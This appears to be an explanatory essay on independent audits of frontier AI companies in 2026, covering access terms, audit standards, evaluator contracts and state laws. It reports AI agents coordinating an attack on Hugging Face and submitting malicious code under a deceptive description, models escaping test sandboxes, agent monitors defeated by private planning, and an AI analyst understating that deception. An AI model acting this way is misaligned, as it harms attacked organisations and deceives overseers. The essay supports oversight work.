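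Auditors need access to employees as well as documents and software. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An employee can point to the one log that matters, or explain why a team ignored a rule.

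Auditors should also keep some ordinary customer accounts that nobody can trace to them. Krywko reports that the nonprofit lab Transluce found models behaved slightly differently depending on who seemed to be asking, and gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to work for AI companies. An auditor who uses only a special account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

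### No agreed pass mark

Even with all this access, an auditor can confirm a result but has no agreed standard for whether it is good enough. In the invented safety note, testers got past the classifier in 3 of 500 attempts, or 0.6%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 115 attempts for an even chance of getting through. That rate may be acceptable if the company closes suspicious accounts after five attempts, and unacceptable if it lets attackers keep trying.

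Without a common standard, auditors often have to judge a company against its own framework. Like SB 53, such an audit can favour companies with weak rules, because those rules are easier to meet.

The developers' Forum and the advocates of auditing agree that this gap exists. The Forum writes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare, and Brundage and colleagues find no criteria that are both widely accepted and detailed enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is little consensus on what outside assessments should include or how companies should act on the results. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing complete AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and most had no independent outside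 auditor.

A group of evaluators has published a first standard for auditors, AEF-1, which mainly covers the terms of their work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that auditors can adapt to different situations and that would settle practical matters, such as when a company should share information about training and whether auditors should use company laptops.

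Researchers disagree more about how fixed audit standards should be than about whether they are needed. A single threshold would make results easy to compare, but companies could train their models to meet it, and it might soon be out of date. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) instead recommends common rules for the evidence behind a claim, with thresholds that vary by use and risk. Auditors would have to justify their choices and explain how restricted access limits their conclusions. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* proposes a permanent body to update standards, because fixed ones become outdated quickly and grow in number.

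The FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law, would have outside experts assess whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026) that supports the bill. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) dates the bill to 23 July 2026. The bill would move this judgement from the company to the experts, who would still have to decide what "acceptable" means.

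Until a common standard exists, the auditor and the company can at least set a pass mark before the tests begin, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For the invented classifier, they could agree on 2,000 new attacks and publish in advance that the classifier fails if more than two succeed. Critics could still call that pass mark too lenient, but the company couldn't change it after seeing the results.

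## Independence, access and the right to publish

Even after agreeing on a question and a pass mark, an auditor still works with the developer's data, often in its offices, under a contract the developer helped to write. That contract can let the developer choose the tests, keep its staff away from the auditor or delete findings before others read them. The terms of an audit therefore affect how far readers can trust its conclusions.

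The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped to launch according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), has tried to set minimum terms. Its AEF-1 standard defines a first set, and METR, Transluce and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio have begun to use it. On 18 September 2026 the Forum added an open letter about evaluators who work inside a company, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They ask frontier developers to meet five conditions:

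1. Choose independent evaluators and leave them full editorial control. The developer must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff.
3. Let evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and let them speak directly to the company's board.
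4. Don't punish evaluators for unflattering findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which would benefit from these conditions. Readers can still judge each condition by asking what a company could hide without it.

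### What the contract must settle

The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluators, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. METR is stricter. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of tokens at normal prices, at OpenAI's expense, when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Refusing fees reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't end it, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's goodwill to get access next time.

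The contract should also let the auditor choose its methods. OpenAI describes its earlier outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods. But this freedom is worth less if the company has already limited what the auditor can study. METR would rather examine three aspects of a developer's internal work: what its past incidents reveal and whether training hides evidence of worse behaviour; whether its internal agents could do serious harm undetected; and how much AI is speeding up its research. A company could let an evaluator run any test on one public model and still prevent the evaluator from examining any of these.

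Access to staff needs its own clause because a developer can grant access to documents and still control what the auditor hears. The Forum wants candid one-on-one conversations. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

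Companies also have good reasons to want confidentiality. CNA reported in October that they worry evaluators could take secrets to competitors. Several evaluators work for more than one developer. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels, from public to information that only a few of its own staff may see. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents show why developers ask about an evaluator's security. The contract should list what the auditor must keep secret, since a general duty of secrecy could cover the findings.

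The contract has to settle the permitted reasons for redaction, the deadline and whether the auditor may tell readers about the cuts. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Intellectual property is the hardest of these reasons to limit, because how a company trained a model may be both a valuable secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes, according to NDTV.

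The right to describe redactions matters because a missing passage can mislead readers. Suppose an auditor finds that the hypothetical flaw-finding model's classifier doesn't cover some customers, and the developer removes the paragraph. Readers will assume that the classifier covers everyone unless the auditor can write "The company removed a passage that weakens our conclusion about coverage". They would then know not to rely on that conclusion, and the customers' names would remain secret. The Forum's letter calls for openness about an evaluation's terms but doesn't name this right. METR added it on 14 October, when it proposed that developers let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access.

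Protection from retaliation is the hardest part to write into a contract. A clause can stop a company from suing over an honest finding or ending the work early, but the company can still choose not to hire the same auditor again. The Forum therefore also wants evaluators to have funding that would continue after a critical report.

For the invented model, the main terms could read:

The auditor will check whether the classifier is on wherever the release safety note states that it is. The company pays a fixed fee in advance. The auditor chooses its tests, reads the change records directly and may speak privately to anyone who works on the classifier. The company will not punish employees for answering the auditor's questions. The company has ten working days to request redactions that protect customers' data, trade secrets or security. The auditor will mark each redaction, name its category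 and state whether it affects the conclusions, and may then publish. The company may end the contract early only if the auditor breaks the security rules. An arbitrator accepted by both sides decides disputes about redactions and early termination.

The company would still have chosen the auditor, which is the weakness that all the arrangements of 2026 share.

### The arrangements of 2026

Anthropic came closest to the Forum's conditions. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted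 information. Anthropic is also encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

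Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic will consider moving it up after its current review. Anthropic is also working on an agreement for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. If Accenture does significant other business with Anthropic, Faculty would fail the Forum's first condition.

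OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, gives each of four organisations a separate task. It followed a smaller pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI. The table compares these arrangements with the Forum's letter, using the terms reported by NDTV, CNA, ITPro and thezvi.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Main shortfall |
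|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people, with access close to that of the company's risk teams | No veto; METR can challenge redactions publicly | Model architecture and legally privileged material are off limits |
| **Anthropic's second tier** | More information than the first tier | No approval needed; evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | Less access than employees have |
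| **Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio** | Enough for one narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval | The evaluator lacks editorial control |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, records and staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions | Restricted conversations with staff |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one large training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | The first phase covers only that run |
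| **Transluce at OpenAI** | OpenAI's alignment tests of trained models | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | A narrow task |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The inner workings of models in training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| **METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI** | Two people, accompanied on site; internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact | The evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |

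METR's access at Anthropic still falls short of the Forum's standard, which would let a company withhold only the data of customers and other third parties. Anthropic also withholds the model's architecture and legally privileged information. Withholding the architecture could matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The exception for legal advice is easier to defend, because sharing it with outsiders may end its legal protection.

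Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is fair for the inspectors' daily work and access. But a bank can't choose its supervisor or ask it to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

Goodfire's task fits the Forum's idea of an embedded evaluator least well. OpenAI wants its help with monitoring, debugging and aligning models during training. This may well make the models safer, but thezvi considers it close to contract work. Thezvi's post also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Declining kept Goodfire formally independent, but readers of its findings should still know about a possible sale, and a contract can require an evaluator to disclose such talks.

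### Altman's promise and what OpenAI delivered

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, which he described as "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced its programme two months later, it presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and that OpenAI admitted them without being forced to, but concludes that the programme does not deliver what Altman promised.

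Critics focus on three restrictions. First, if someone who is not on an approved list of employees contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that person. An employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a problem may therefore have to let the company know first. Second, none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and third, only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, according to Von Arx.

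Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can report it if the logs show the gap. If no log exists, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

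There is a good case for this rule, because employees can be wrong and an auditor shouldn't publish gossip. It works well for facts that leave a record, but not for things that rarely do, such as a manager pressing someone to finish a test early. OpenAI can keep these out of the report by refusing to confirm them, although it can't hide the refusal. A fairer rule would let Apollo report such a statement without naming its sources if several employees had made it independently.

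OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get statements about things they learned informally.

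The reply about standards is weak, since AEF-1 and the Forum's letter both existed before the announcement. Neither binds OpenAI or has the whole industry's agreement, but the company could have explained which of their conditions it rejected and why. The argument that this is only a first phase is stronger, because the terms have improved since the summer pilot. METR and Redwood couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted in that pilot, while Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo also reports that OpenAI isn't allowed to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

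OpenAI could also argue that precise tasks produce clearer answers than general access. Six people testing four specific claims may learn more about them than six people who can look anywhere. But Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and gave METR much wider access a month earlier, so OpenAI would need to explain why it can't do the same.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The programme also drew suspicion because OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs around the beginning of October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

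Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

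Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three dismissed researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and published it on 8 October. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They also urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

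OpenAI answered the next day with a statement, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed in their letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They added that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, and that it agreed with the letter that being able to monitor frontier models is important.

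Both sides agree that the stated reason for the dismissals was how the researchers handled information. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less critical employees for the same thing. It's possible that a researcher shared something he shouldn't have and that the company treated him more harshly because he was a critic. Neither side has published the messages that would help outsiders decide.

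Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship, and METR is one of the four assessors in the November programme. However, Korbak sees the programme's limits as a sign that OpenAI is quietly withdrawing Altman's promise.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators will probably tell evaluators less, especially if they don't know which rule those colleagues broke. The Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. SB 53's protection for safety staff covers reports to the authorities, which don't include METR. A developer could reduce the fear by putting in writing what staff may tell an evaluator, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal that involves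 such contact.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outsider can achieve with moderate access. The first review, published in October 2025, concerned sabotage, meaning harm that a model causes by covertly working against its developer or users. Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, an alignment audit and the observed behaviour of models in use (METR, 2025). METR wrote that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The review was therefore better evidence of the quality of Anthropic's reasoning than of its honesty.

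In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, and METR (2026) counted five passages among the non-public evidence it received. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Its review discussed the redactions, so readers knew that Anthropic had withheld material and that someone outside the company had read it.

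METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the wording and the broad answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

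METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own later tests indicated that the model couldn't do such work in key fields and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated part of its research might keep this secret.

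Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's argument depended heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public couldn't see. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. It published both its original review and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what Anthropic's first version got wrong.

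METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews, both concerning Anthropic's August risk report. One, published on 20 October, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the other, published on 5 November, covers automated research. In mid-November, Boise State Public Radio described growing concern about a recent report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. It didn't name the report, but the subject and date fit METR's November review.

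When Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time. Management would have less control over what outsiders examine if the trustees requested the review.

### Testing the monitors and reviewing biological risks

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which drew on assessments from February and March. During that period, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the role of a misbehaving model and defeated existing monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

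METR nevertheless concluded that current models would find this very hard. The researcher had made notes and planned in private, and monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could have read those notes. The result is therefore less reassuring for models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

SecureBio has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Because SecureBio is in Anthropic's first tier, it needs permission to publish this review. That is understandable, since a careless sentence on this subject could help an attacker, but Anthropic could prevent the same harm by removing dangerous details, as it can with evaluators in the second tier. Requiring permission also lets Anthropic block findings that contain no dangerous details and are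 merely embarrassing. If SecureBio's review is favourable, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In August, METR and Redwood examined how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. OpenAI gave both groups internal records of the incident. METR had planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI, but the data had gaps, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to review more records and run further experiments.

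METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The public learned from these findings that the attack had involved large-scale coordination, which a simple description of a breach would not have shown.

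However, the investigation covered only one week of activity and a fixed list of questions, and OpenAI could redact the published text. METR also could not run new tests on the model most responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't use it either. These measures were a sensible precaution against another attack, but they prevented METR from finding out how the model would have behaved under slightly different conditions.

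METR had too little time to read all of the records, so it relied heavily on AI to analyze them. It mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the action. METR found no specific evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose, but its staff had to catch the error.

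OpenAI controlled the access, the scope and the redactions, so some critics reject the label "independent" for this report. METR did have far less freedom than a public accident investigator would have, but it published findings that were bad for OpenAI and disclosed most of the limits the critics complain about. The report is therefore good evidence for what METR saw in the records, but weak evidence about whether similar incidents happened outside that week.

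The summer pilot overlapped with this investigation. On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a summary of the pilot that reported several previously unknown weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI received a private 61-page report and told the evaluators that it had since fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring, which would be a chance to check the fixes.

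## Arranging audits for a handful of developers

METR, Apollo and the other private evaluators of 2026 all worked for developers that had chosen them. Companies in other industries also choose their auditors, but an accounting firm usually has many other clients. An auditor of frontier AI would have about six, if the market consists of the companies that signed the White House Accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. State laws could still cover their companies if they exceed the thresholds for computing power and revenue, which could enlarge the market a little.

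### Working for six clients

If one auditor serves all six developers for equal fees, losing one client would reduce its revenue by about 17%. With a 10% profit margin, it would then lose money unless it cut costs quickly. An accounting firm with 600 equal clients would lose less than 0.2% of its revenue if one left. The AI auditor's managers can work this out before they sign a critical report, so a developer doesn't have to threaten them.

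Developers can also depend on their auditors. If the law requires an audit and only three organisations can do one, a developer that dismisses its auditor may struggle to find another, and outsiders will ask why it dismissed the first. This protects the auditor only where audits are compulsory, since a developer can end a voluntary one.

An auditor with several clients also learns the secrets of direct competitors. It could restrict each employee to one developer, but it would then need many more people. If an audit takes six people four months, two teams (12 people) can audit six developers in a year. With the restriction, the auditor needs six teams, or 36 people, and each person has audit work for only a third of the year.

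However, an auditor benefits from seeing inside several companies. In 2026 models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked real organisations from test environments that were supposed to contain them. An auditor that had found a faulty environment at one company could have looked for the same fault at the other five. The auditor might have struggled to hide where it learned of the fault, because anonymity gives little protection in such a small group. Similarly, from 2029 Illinois officials must give the legislature a yearly report with anonymised information on serious AI incidents, and readers may well guess which company each incident concerns.

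Few people know both how frontier models behave and how to check a company's controls, and developers compete to hire them. Barring everyone who has worked for a developer would make auditors more independent but leave fewer of them. A milder rule could bar people from auditing a former employer for two years and make them disclose any shares they still hold.

One weak audit also matters more when each company has a large share of the users. Suppose each of six developers has one serious problem, and each audit has a 10% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one audit misses its problem is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. If a second auditor checked each company independently, this would fall to about 6%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because auditors who use the same methods tend to miss the same things.

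### Five ways to organise the work

The table compares five arrangements. The pooled fund is hypothetical.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Who reads the report | What follows a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers choose** (White House Accord) | The developer | Normally the developer | The companies and their auditors | A committee of the board | The company should fix the problem; the Accord has no penalty |
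| **The state requires audits** (Illinois) | The developer, within rules on independence | The developer | The law, the developer's own framework and general auditing standards | The public and the state, after redaction | The attorney general can sue over violations |
| **The state approves auditors** (California) | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Normally the developer | The state, for the auditors | Depends on the contract and other laws | Depends on other laws |
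| **A government body tests** (CAISSI, AISI) | The government, often by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | The government body | Officials and the developer; the public if they publish | Advice, or action under other laws |
| **A pooled fund assigns auditors** | The fund's board | All developers | The board or a separate standards body | The board, the developer and the public after redaction | Whatever members agreed in advance, such as a full audit |

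### Developers choose: the White House Accord

The Accord is one page long and has four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

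National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, how the auditor should test or whether anyone must publish the results. The Accord also covers only whether controls are "operating as intended", so a classifier designed to stop 40% of attacks could pass if it stopped that share.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, defends the approach. Developers can hire the specialists they want without waiting for the government to license them, and auditors may find a flawed process before it causes harm. If harm does occur, the audit record can help a court distinguish negligence from an unforeseen accident. The Accord is also fast, since its signatories are due to have auditors by the end of 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

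Cato also argues that a new company that never signed would have no duty to follow the Accord, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that courts may later treat as the industry's standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality, since one might hire the firm that designed its controls and give it a narrow task. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but anyone can confirm this gap by reading the Accord.

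### What the signatories have done since September

Two of the six have announced outside evaluators with access to internal systems. Anthropic gave METR access in October, but it had promised such access before the Accord. OpenAI named its four assessors in November and presented them as part of its commitments under the Accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have named an auditor by early December.

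They had no deadline until 3 December, when officials met all the signatories, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
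- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review its compliance.

Each company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. This could work if the auditor helps identify what is missing, but an auditor who writes the standards would later judge its own work.

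The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline falls around 1 February, just after the last of these dates, so the report could easily list who met them.

### Could a broken promise count as deception?

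A company that breaks the Accord may still be deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that this power extends to commitments such as those in the Accord.

According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to that consumer's decision.

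The signatories' own words would help the FTC. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their statement that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. It also quotes a post by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the companies' technology. That post would make it harder for Meta to argue that the promises meant nothing to customers.

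The strength of a case would depend on the breach. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had never examined them, the FTC could cite a false statement. A company that hired a friendly auditor for a narrow task would be harder to pursue, because the Accord doesn't define independence. A company that missed the January date for its board committee could point out that it had only promised to "aim" for that date.

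The FTC would also have to be willing to act. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force (Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). He therefore helps run the government's relations with the companies whose promises he would enforce. If the FTC didn't act, states could still sue under their own laws against deception, as California's suit against OpenAI shows.

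Enforcement could also burden the auditors. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC is investigating METR, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, over incidents in which agents left their sandboxes. A large developer can hand such an inquiry to its lawyers, but responding may take up much of a small evaluator's time.

### A yearly audit by law: Illinois

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have audits but will still let them choose the auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The law applies to the same developers as California's SB 53. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

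Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. The auditor must employ or hire experts in the safety of frontier models. It gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on site and can restrict copying and note-taking.

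In its report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report also lists the people who took part, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor signs it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask for the report also get it with the permitted redactions. The developer makes these redactions, so it and its auditor may be the only ones who ever read the full text.

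This arrangement has clear advantages over the Accord. Every large developer must take part each year, even if it would rather not, and developers can't confine a critical report to a board committee. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, can use the findings in court. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has agreed on detailed ones for frontier AI. The audit mostly checks whether the company follows the framework it wrote for itself. It doesn't cover the duty to report incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in a different section of the act.

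The rule on financial interests may also be too narrow. A consultancy that earns $2 million from auditing a developer and $50 million from other work for it would have a strong reason to please the developer, even if neither owns any part of the other. The act allows payment for services and doesn't define "financial interest", so a court might have to decide whether the larger contract counts.

The penalty for skipping an audit is low too. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so a cynical developer could save money by paying the first fine instead. Bad publicity and higher fines later make this less attractive.

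A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit, but only if it required equivalent audits and incident reports. The Accord would not qualify as written because it does not require incident reports.

### Approved auditors: California

Illinois requires an audit but doesn't approve auditors. California doesn't require developers to use approved auditors, but it is setting up ways to approve them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the subject on 9 September 2026.

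SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to certify "independent verification organisations", according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. His office describes the framework as voluntary, with requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. Working groups will help identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

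The approach leaves developers a choice while making it harder to pass off a friendly consultant as an auditor. Customers and courts don't have to investigate each organisation's qualifications, and auditors can still compete on method. The timing also fits Illinois's audit requirement, which begins on the date California has set for certification. A developer could meet that requirement by using an organisation that California has certified, although Illinois doesn't require this.

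A developer that expects a bad result can decline a voluntary assessment. State approval also covers the auditor, not each audit, so a well-qualified auditor could still get only three days with a model and no access to staff. Readers might mistake the certificate for state approval of the model.

The small number of auditors makes it difficult to set the entry standard. If it is strict, perhaps only two or three organisations will qualify, and the state will hesitate to remove one that nobody can replace, but a lax standard would make the certificate mean little. Large accounting firms may also handle the paperwork more easily than a small nonprofit that understands the models better. California could reduce this problem by certifying organisations for single fields, so that a group of biologists could assess biological risks without having to show it can audit a board.

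### Government testers

Government bodies already test frontier models. AISI found the supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra, and CAISSI, the US testing centre called CAISI until autumn 2026, tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Neither loses income if it annoys a developer. They can use classified information about weapons and attackers that no private auditor would get. They can also run the same test on several companies' models, which would make release safety notes much easier to compare.

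Governments have their own interests, though. They buy AI, want their own companies to lead, and may be in a dispute with the developer they are testing, as the American government was with Anthropic in 2026. A developer may also show less to testers whose findings could lead to an order against it. Cato notes that the government hasn't explained whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. Such protection could let an auditor's mistake shield a dangerous company, but without it companies have less reason to volunteer bad news.

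Both bodies mainly examine models and safeguards. To audit a company, they would also have to check board minutes, internal access records and how managers treat staff who object. AISI has no power to demand this information from an American company. Government testing therefore works best as one part of an audit, especially for weapons and cyberattacks, where the government knows most.

### A pooled fund

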